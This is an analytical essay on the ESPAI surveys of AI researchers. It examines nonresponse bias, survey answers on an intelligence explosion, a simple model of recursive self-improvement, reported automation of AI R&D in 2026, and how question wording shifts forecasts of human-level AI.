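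Payment should help with both kinds of question, since it gives people a reason to answer even if the subject bores them. Before the main survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50, or the same amount to charity, to a random 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group with the offer replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, but only 15% took part. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A sample with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who reply think differently from the rest.

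Some critics also suspected that sceptics had started the questionnaire and left in disgust. This hardly happened in 2023. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. The higher dropout rate that year also makes the 13-year fall a little harder to interpret, because the people who left may not have been typical.

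The remaining check is to look up facts about people who did not reply and compare them with respondents. In 2016, Grace and colleagues did this with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2019, respondents were somewhat less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work in universities. In 2023, women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and people with a first degree from Asia at about 84%.

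The last of these figures allows a rough estimate of the error. Suppose that people who studied in Asia made up 40% of those invited in 2023. At 84% of the usual response rate, they would account for about 34% of the replies. If the regional gap were still 44 years, as it was in 2016, restoring the missing six percentage points would bring the combined date forward by roughly three years. This error makes the published date too late, which is the opposite of what the critics suspected.

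These comparisons cover only traits the surveyors could look up, such as age, country and number of citations. Researchers who match on all three can still hold opposite views about AGI, which public profiles don't record. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they could not rule out bias from factors they had not measured.

In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Even if all of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, the other respondents would still have given it a chance of about 46% by that year, compared with 50% for the whole group. People with a special interest in the subject therefore can't have moved the date very far. But their small share is also a reason for less confidence in the forecast, since more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the timing.

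The most serious remaining possibility is a milder, more general bias, in which researchers who are hopeful about their field are slightly more willing to take a fifteen-minute survey about its future. If this bias stayed the same size, it would make every round's date somewhat too early without affecting the changes between rounds. But it may have grown in 2023, when AI was in the news every day and researchers newly impressed by ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer than a year before. The survey's payment and vague wording would have reduced this effect, but we cannot tell from the published comparisons whether they removed it.

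## Survey answers on an intelligence explosion

A forecast of when HLMI will arrive does not settle whether runaway progress would follow. Grace and colleagues asked three questions about this in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. The answers are easier to interpret if the reader first understands the argument for an intelligence explosion and where it could fail.

### The feedback argument

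In the modern version of Good's argument, AI systems take over the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. A company can run many copies of a program at once, so it has far more researchers than it could hire. The better systems they produce then do the next round of research.

This loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. Better systems do research faster, but the remaining discoveries are harder because earlier systems have already made the easy ones. Each improvement takes less time than the one before only if research speed grows faster than the difficulty. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows down even though machines are doing the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Good's argument.

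A simple equation covers both cases:

dA/dt = k·A^φ

Here A is the level of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly current capability affects the speed of further progress. In the following illustration, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so capability at first grows at 10% a year.

| φ | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes | A after 10 years | A after 20 years |
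|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 | infinite |

When φ is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential, as with compound interest. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

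To find the length of that period, we add up the time needed for every small gain between the starting level and infinity. If A starts at 1, the total is 1 / (k × (φ − 1)). With k = 0.1, this is 20 years for φ = 1.5 and 100 years for φ = 1.1. Mathematicians call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity. Ord (2026) remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that futurists took up the word "often with an almost mystical undertone".

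Anyone who uses this model to name a date for the singularity is therefore mostly guessing φ. Changing φ from 1.1 to 1.2 brings the date forward from 100 years to 50, and changing it to 1.05 pushes the date back to 200. Early observations don't help much, because after ten years capability is 2.7 if φ is 1 and 2.9 if φ is 1.1. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to tell these apart reliably, even though capability reaches infinity after a century if φ is 1.1 and never does if φ is 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point with a different model, in which AI progress can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate, and can also be rapid without being self-reinforcing.

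The date also depends on the form of the equation. If the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord uses this example to show that progress can accelerate without limit but never reach a singularity.

### What determines φ, and what stops the curve

Several recent models of the feedback loop build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on how much they have already discovered. Adding researchers brings less than proportional gains because they duplicate each other's work. Ideas also become harder to find over time, which keeps φ, the exponent on past discoveries with the number of researchers held fixed, below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that this fits evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors,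 where steady progress has required ever more research effort.

Automation can raise φ because the number of researchers is no longer fixed. If AI systems do the research on a given stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. For example, if φ would be 0.5 with a fixed human workforce, and the speed of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.7, then φ becomes 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 once AI does all the research. Ord cautions that such models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent.

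Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability would become infinite. A curve with φ above 1 might describe part of the future well and then stop fitting, as exponential growth describes a population's early growth until food runs short. Computing power is one likely constraint, because a company that has ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips cannot run ten times as many experiments. Data is another likely constraint. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can partly make up for this in mathematics and coding by learning from their own attempts once these have been checked.

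Another constraint is time, which Ord thinks modellers have neglected. He calls the time needed to go once around the loop the "generation time", and shows that capability can't become infinite by any date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If it always took three months, and each generation were ten times as capable as the last, capability would rise 10,000-fold in a year, which most people would call an explosion even though it is finite.

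### The three ESPAI questions

Grace and colleagues first asked respondents how likely they thought an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct", giving them five ranges of probability to choose from. The argument was that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI". In "less than 5 years", this feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast).

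For the other two questions, respondents assumed that HLMI had arrived. For both two years and thirty years after its arrival, they estimated the probability that global technological progress would have become dramatically faster and the probability that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. The question about professions is close to Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence. The table gives the median answers.

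| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument broadly correct | about even (41–60%) | about even (41–60%) | about even (41–60%) |
| Dramatically faster technological progress, 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than people, 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better than people, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

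Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave "substantial credence to the possibility". A speed-up spread over three decades is compatible with gradual change, so the 80% figure for thirty years after HLMI is not necessarily a forecast of an explosion.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. On the first question in 2016, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The median answer was "about even", but it was on the border with "unlikely" because half of respondents thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely.

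The estimates for two years after HLMI varied just as much. In 2016, at least a quarter of respondents gave dramatically faster technological progress a chance of 5% or less, and at least another quarter gave it 50% or more. For machines vastly better than people, the corresponding figures were 1% and 25%.

The median answers about what would follow HLMI stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, even though the 50% date for HLMI itself moved 13 years earlier. This could be reasonable, because ChatGPT suggested that HLMI might come sooner but may have given researchers little evidence about whether improvements get easier or harder to find once machines do the research. But the medians of 10%, 20% and 80% are also round numbers that people choose when they have no detailed view, and a median at a round number can stay the same while many individual answers change.

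### Does "about even" fit with 20% and 10%?

The answers appear to conflict, because the median respondent gave the argument roughly an even chance of being correct but only a 20% chance that progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI.

Much of this difference could come from the deadlines, since the argument allows up to five years. Suppose someone gives dramatically faster progress a 20% chance within two years of HLMI, and assumes that its chance each year stays constant until it happens. Her probability for five years is then 43%, which is within the "about even" range. The match is only rough, because the same assumption gives 96% for thirty years, well above the median of 80%.

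The argument also assumes that AI systems are already doing nearly all research, while HLMI requires only that they be able to. Laboratories might need a few years to hand over the work, especially if they had to build more computers first. Someone who firmly believed in the feedback loop could therefore still doubt that it would produce a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI.

The 10% for machines vastly better than people is lower still, but this too is consistent, because millions of AI researchers no better than good human ones might speed up technology enormously without being vastly better than people at every profession.

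Another explanation is that it is easier to agree that a plausible argument has some merit than to put a high probability on a specific event. The argument was only that the loop "could" speed up progress, and respondents only had to judge whether it was "broadly correct". Respondents also received random subsets of the questions, so the three medians may be based partly on different people's answers. The 20% figure is the better guide to what researchers expected, because it is a probability for an event with a deadline.

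The simple model also shows why someone could accept the feedback loop and still reject the argument as worded. When φ is above 1, the annual growth rate reaches ten times its starting value once 90% of the time until the model reaches infinity has passed. In the illustration, this takes 18 years if φ is 1.5 and 90 years if φ is 1.1, both longer than the five-year deadline.

These answers weaken any claim that researchers predict a singularity by 2047. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by that year and a median 20% chance of dramatically faster progress two years after HLMI. Multiplying the two gives about a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and leads to an explosion within two years. This calculation is crude because it combines an averaged forecast with a median and leaves out explosions that begin before HLMI or more than two years after it.

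Researchers at the leading AI companies might give higher figures. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more sceptical of an explosion than those at the leading companies. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia, so the medians mostly reflect the more sceptical group. Company researchers see new systems before anyone else does, but they also have careers and often money invested in rapid progress.

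Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, on a smaller acceleration with a nearer deadline. Participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts.

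### How much AI research machines do in 2026

The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that machines can do AI research, a prospect that once seemed remote to survey respondents. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Europe gave a median of 80 years before machines could fully take over an AI researcher's job. The median was 109 years among those who had studied in Asia and 124 among those who had studied in North America. Ten years later, AI companies report that their systems already do a large part of this work.

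Most of the figures come from the AI companies, which sell the systems they describe and choose what to measure. Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

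Even if the figures are accurate, they measure the share of the work that AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 74%, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. A few tasks that machines can't do could therefore limit how fast the whole loop runs. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

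CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes two ways to interpret the growing use of AI in AI research. Some observers see it as the early stages of the loop that Good described. Others compare it to earlier tools, such as modern programming languages and spreadsheets, which made people more productive without starting an intelligence explosion. To decide between these views, we need to know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

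Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the human workforce and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model it would if three quantities multiplied together come to more than 1:

- The return to research. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort put into research have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at about 1.
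- The effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. They estimate this at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests.
- The effect of greater capability on research effort. This is the hardest to measure.

The third quantity must therefore be greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by that much.

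To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a baseline, because when it was released in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean 2 to 4% per point.

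The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. Using it in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% gain. They call their calculation "very rough" and say that the gain per point has probably been rising. The calculation is better evidence that nobody yet has the data to tell whether an explosion has begun than that one has not.

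Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI research were fully automated, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The paper's 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

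Whether this workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on what Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort. Like φ in the simple model, these must be above 1 for progress to speed up. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

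This resembles the claim that ESPAI respondents judged, but it has a shorter deadline and concerns progress in AI rather than in all technology. It also depends on nothing else getting in the way, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on that as mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but nobody knows whether experiments do need it. Chan and colleagues think an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for. They agree that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

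An acceleration might also be limited to some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to begin in work that machines can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, than across the whole economy. The explosion could then begin before HLMI, and the ESPAI answers about two and thirty years after HLMI don't cover that case.

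## How the wording of a question moves the date

Opinion surveys usually record what people answer but not why. The ESPAI surveys can also show whether the wording of a question affects the answers, because Grace and colleagues put different versions of the timing question to randomly chosen groups of respondents. If the groups are large, they should hold nearly the same opinions on average, so when one group gives a much later date, the difference must come from the version it received. Medical trials use the same logic when they give a drug to a random half of the patients.

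### Every task and every job

The largest difference is between HLMI, which requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL, which sets the same standard for "any occupation". The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

| Year asked | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
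| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for FAOL reached 50% after 122 years, or in 2138. Some accounts give the date as 2136, which matches the rounded figure of 120 years that Grace and colleagues used in the summary of their first paper.

These dates are in the wrong order, because FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. A surgeon's tasks, for example, include examining patients, planning operations, cutting and stitching. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, makes this point about the first round, where respondents put FAOL more than seventy years after HLMI.

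Respondents forecast later dates for automating some single jobs than for automating "every task" (HLMI). In 2016 the combined forecast for HLMI was 45 years, while median estimates for automating an AI researcher's job ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. In 2023 the forecast dates for automating the jobs of surgeons and AI researchers were still later than the date for HLMI.

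Charts that mix the two kinds of question can therefore mislead. In 2016 respondents thought machines would be able to produce publishable mathematics in about 43 years, decades before they could replace an AI researcher. But the mathematics question described a narrow task, proving theorems good enough for a top journal, while the AI research question described a whole occupation, so the gap doesn't show that AI research is harder than mathematics. Grace warns that a question about the job of "math researcher" should have produced a later date too.

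The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts appears in more than one group of respondents. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia forecast HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while people who had studied in North America forecast them in 74 and 169. Both groups expected the last job to be automated at least seventy years after the last task.

The FAOL date also moved more between rounds. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13. Anyone following FAOL alone would have concluded that researchers became much more pessimistic about AI progress in the years before ChatGPT.

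Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the results for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had received far more coverage than those for full automation of labour (FAOL), although the survey papers give both. As a result, the public has mostly heard the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two.

### Two other differences between the questions

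Besides "tasks" versus "occupations", Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions that might explain the gap, but they say they don't know what does.

One difference in wording is that only the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) included an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) could allow for such disruption, which should make their dates later.

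The instruction probably can't account for much of a gap this large. In 2023, among respondents who estimated probabilities for set years, the median chance within twenty years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If the two events were really the same and only the risk of disruption separated the answers, disruption would have to prevent the event in 14 of every 15 cases in which it would otherwise have happened by 2043. Someone who believed that would be predicting that disruption will almost certainly derail AI research within two decades.

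In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues left out the instruction when they asked new respondents about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which provides a rough test of its effect. The combined forecast was 2060, close to the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022, so leaving out the instruction evidently didn't push the answer into the next century. However, the event was easier than HLMI, which could have hidden a moderate effect.

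The second difference is that the FAOL question followed questions about individual occupations, while the HLMI question came on its own. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen, before giving a date for all occupations.

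By that point, a respondent has already named a job she thinks will be extremely hard for machines, and may have written "80 years" next to it. She can't sensibly give an earlier date for all jobs. A respondent asked about HLMI hasn't given such a number, and may never think of the hardest cases.

The 2023 results fit this explanation. Among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, the average date, with the most extreme answers trimmed, was about 32 years earlier than in 2022 for the self-chosen last occupation and about 38 years earlier for FAOL. The date for truck drivers hardly moved. If people derive their FAOL date from the hardest job they can think of, the FAOL and last-occupation dates should move together. But they would also move together if both reflected a general change of mood about the distant future, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

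When respondents in 2023 named the last occupation to become automatable, the largest group of answers, 91 of them, was jobs in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Another 77 answers were jobs in the sciences, and 56 were medical jobs. This may be because researchers know best what is difficult about their own work, or because they underrate the difficulty of other people's.

An experiment could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Some respondents would answer the FAOL question without first considering any jobs, and others would consider the jobs before answering the HLMI question. Two more groups would test the instruction about disruption, one answering the FAOL question with it and the other answering the HLMI question without it. In the published surveys, the two questions differ in all these ways at once, so the gap between 2047 and 2116 is the combined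 effect of all the differences.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The other experiment in these surveys is cleaner because the event stays the same. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated in how many years the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated how likely the event was within 10 years, within 20 years and by a later year (the fixed-years framing).

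Both questions ask for points on the same cumulative distribution, so a consistent person would describe the same curve in either format. Grace and colleagues call the two framings "logically equivalent", apart from the points they sample, but report that their respondents do not treat them as equivalent.

In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 in the fixed-probabilities group and by 2057 in the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 comes from merging the two groups.

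The disagreement is visible in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. This table gives the median answers from 2023, as reported by Adamczewski.

| What respondents estimated | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
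| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, the median respondent in the first group put the 50% point at 20 years. In the second group, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The groups already differed at the 10% point, which the first put at 5 years and the second at 10. The difference is large at 40 years, where linear interpolation between the first group's 50% and 90% answers gives about 77%, compared with the second group's 50%.

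The FAOL answers are harder to compare because the fixed-years question only went up to 50 years. The first group gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the 10% that the second group gave for 50 years. The effect is in the same direction as for HLMI.

The last date listed was 40 years ahead for the question about tasks (HLMI) and 50 years ahead for the one about jobs (FAOL). The mismatch was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. As a result, the answers to the two questions can't be compared directly at any late date.

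The framing affects forecasts even for a single familiar job, so the vagueness of "every task" cannot fully explain its effect. In 2023, only about 15% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point for retail salespeople 20 years away or later. About half of the fixed-years group expressed the same belief by giving a chance of 50% or less within 20 years.

The result has also repeated in every round. In the 2016 data, the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the predicted wait for HLMI by about 29%, after adjusting for region, seniority and other traits. That year's unadjusted medians gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years under this framing and a 30% chance under the other.

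Zhang and colleagues found the effect again in 2019. They report that waits were 57% shorter in the fixed-probabilities framing, but their statistical model implies about 43%. The model uses the logarithm of the waiting time, so its coefficient of −0.57 means that the wait is multiplied by about 0.57. (The 49% they report for researchers who studied in Asia should likewise be a little under 40%.) They also warn that none of the significant results in this analysis would survive a strict correction for the number of factors tested. This is less of a concern for the framing effect because it has appeared more than once.

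These differences complicate comparisons with other polls. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so their median of 2040 should be compared with the 2023 fixed-probabilities group's answer of 20 years, or 2043. Comparing it with 2047 would mix the effect of question format with differences between the groups surveyed.

The wording can move the date by 17 years within a survey round, but it was the same in 2022 and 2023, so it can't explain why forecasts got shorter between those rounds. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

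### Extrapolating from one's own field

Grace and colleagues also tried estimating the date from past progress, without asking anyone to predict the future. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time.

The researchers turned each answer into a forecast by assuming a constant pace. Suppose someone has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks the field has covered a quarter of the distance in that time. At that pace, the whole distance should take 20 years, of which 15 remain.

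The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The formula in the paper's appendix divides the time worked by the share of progress, which gives the total time from when the respondent started work. Unless the researchers then subtracted the years already worked, the time remaining would be less than 19 years.

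They regard 19 years as an overestimate for a different reason. Most respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and the calculation doesn't include this. But the faster pace may not continue. The last part of the distance may be the hardest, as it has been for self-driving cars, and the median respondent had only about five years of experience to extrapolate from.

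The extrapolation and the HLMI question both give about twenty years, but they measure different things, so their agreement doesn't show that FAOL is the outlier. The extrapolation's median of 19 years means that half of the respondents expect their own area to have reached human level by then, if the pace holds. It gives no direct information about the other half, or about work that nobody in the sample studies. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are methods and don't correspond to any set of human tasks. Grace and colleagues accept that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do everything, but argue only that it would be surprising if most fields got there much earlier or much later than HLMI.

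The projection is still a useful check on the direct answers. It suggests that a date in the 2040s fits the pace researchers believe they have seen in their own work, while a date in the next century would require that pace to slow or a large part of human work to lie outside their fields.

### From half of all tasks to 99%

HLMI and FAOL both require machines to be able to do all human work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked instead about increasing shares of that work. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and distinguished tasks from jobs because an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

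Respondents first estimated what share of these tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten years. They then estimated how many years it would take for AI systems to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing certain shares of the tasks as well as a typical person. Some of these questions allowed a separate system for each kind of task, while others required one "broadly capable" system to do the whole share.

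| What AI can do | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, separate systems | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| 90% of tasks, separate systems | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| 99% of tasks, separate systems | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

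When the question asked about AI doing 99% of human tasks instead of 90%, the median forecast doubled from 25 years to 50. Five respondents said AI would never be able to do half of all tasks, and 15 said it would never do 99%.

Changing a few words in a definition, such as "all" to "almost all", should therefore move a forecast by decades. Respondents who saw the targets one after another clearly noticed this, but those who see only one target may not. A year later, Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of tasks, with no other share for comparison, and their respondents' forecast was 41 years away. That is much closer to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' figure for 99% of tasks than to their figure for 90%.

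The two surveys differ in other ways that could explain part of this. For these forecasts, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities framing, which produces earlier dates. More than a quarter of their complete responses came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Still, the comparison suggests that people who are asked a single question about nearly all human work respond to the general idea of human-level AI more than to the percentage.

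Requiring a single system made less difference. It added 7.5 years to the median wait for AI to do 90% of tasks and nothing to the wait for 99%, perhaps because respondents thought that anything able to do 99% of human work would have to be general anyway.

### Anchoring and breaking an event into parts

The form of a question can change a numerical answer. In a classic experiment published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. People had started from an irrelevant number and not moved far enough away from it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

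Forecasts about AI can show such swings too. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were far lower when they first saw the odds of some rare events as examples, and answers to the different versions of the question differed by a factor of almost a million. The AI researchers in ESPAI have more training with numbers and know more about the subject, so the wording may affect their answers less.

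Anchoring could explain the difference between the two formats if people anchor on their own first answer. In the fixed-probabilities format, a respondent first gives the number of years until a 10% chance, say "5 years". She then moves up from that number for 50% and 90%, but not far enough, so her later dates come out too early. In the fixed-years format, she first gives the chance within ten years, say "10%". She again moves up too little for the later years, so her probabilities come out too low, which implies dates that are too late.

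This can't be the whole explanation, because the groups already differed on their first answers. Researchers could easily test it by asking some respondents for the 90% year or the latest year first, but no published survey reports doing so.

The time periods listed in a question may also affect forecasts. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the questions about narrower milestones in 2019, they changed the periods from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. Forecasts moved earlier for 13 of 18 milestones. Real progress is the natural explanation, particularly since the 2019 questions set a harder standard. But if respondents take the listed periods as a hint about what is plausible, shorter ones would bring some forecasts forward without any change of opinion.

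Misunderstanding of the question may contribute too. In the 2023 survey, about 200 of roughly 2,750 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, which can't be right because the question asked for the total chance by each date. Some of their answers added up to exactly 100%, apparently because they had divided the probability among separate periods. Grace and colleagues removed such answers where they could recognise them. But if a respondent made the same mistake and wrote 10%, 20% and 30%, her answers would have looked consistent, and the survey would have recorded a 30% chance by the last date when she meant 60%. Errors like this make the fixed-years forecasts too late, though nobody knows how common they are.

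Other research is relevant to the questions about tasks and jobs. In experiments published in 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people expected a project, such as their holiday shopping, to take longer if they had first listed its parts. Listing the parts reminds people of steps that are easy to overlook in a general description. Respondents to the FAOL questionnaire do something similar when they consider four jobs and then search for the hardest one.

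If this is the cause, the later date might be the more carefully considered one, since people usually underestimate how long their projects will take, and listing the parts partly corrects for that. But people have shopped before, so they know what the parts are. A researcher who imagines a machine replacing a surgeon may add up obstacles that a single general method would remove at once. She might also treat the jobs as if they have to be automated one after another.

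No one has directly tested these explanations on the questions about HLMI and FAOL, and Zhang and colleagues left the cause for future research. The surveyors have established that the difference between the two formats is real and not limited to AI experts. Grace reports that it also appeared when her team tried the questions on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where members of the public do small paid jobs. Grace and colleagues note that earlier forecasting studies had documented it for other subjects, without settling which format is more accurate.

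### No stable belief, or different events?

Answers may change this much with the wording because respondents have no settled belief about the date and make one up when they see the question. Or respondents may have a belief about each version, and the versions may describe different events.

The second reading can't explain the difference between the two formats, because the event and its definition are identical in both. Respondents who had a cumulative distribution in mind would give answers from the same curve in either format, so the 17-year difference in 2023 shows that most of them don't have one.

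Other results from 2019 support the same conclusion. A person with a coherent picture of AI progress who expects the narrower milestones soon should usually expect human-level AI soon as well. Zhang and colleagues tested for this correlation among their respondents and found no significant one. Each person had dated only three milestones, so the test could have missed a weak correlation, but it should have detected a strong one.

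Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people across 2016 and 2019, which could in principle show how stable individual beliefs are. Forecasts in the fixed-probabilities framing did not change significantly (p = 0.86), while those in the fixed-years framing moved significantly later (p = 0.03). A real change in beliefs should have appeared in both framings, but with so few people in each group, either result could easily be chance.

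Still, the answers are not arbitrary. Respondents educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America, whether the question was about tasks or jobs. Both dates also moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If people were writing down random numbers, these patterns would not appear under both wordings. It seems more likely that a typical respondent has a rough sense of whether human-level AI is near or far off, and that the wording of the question determines the year they give.

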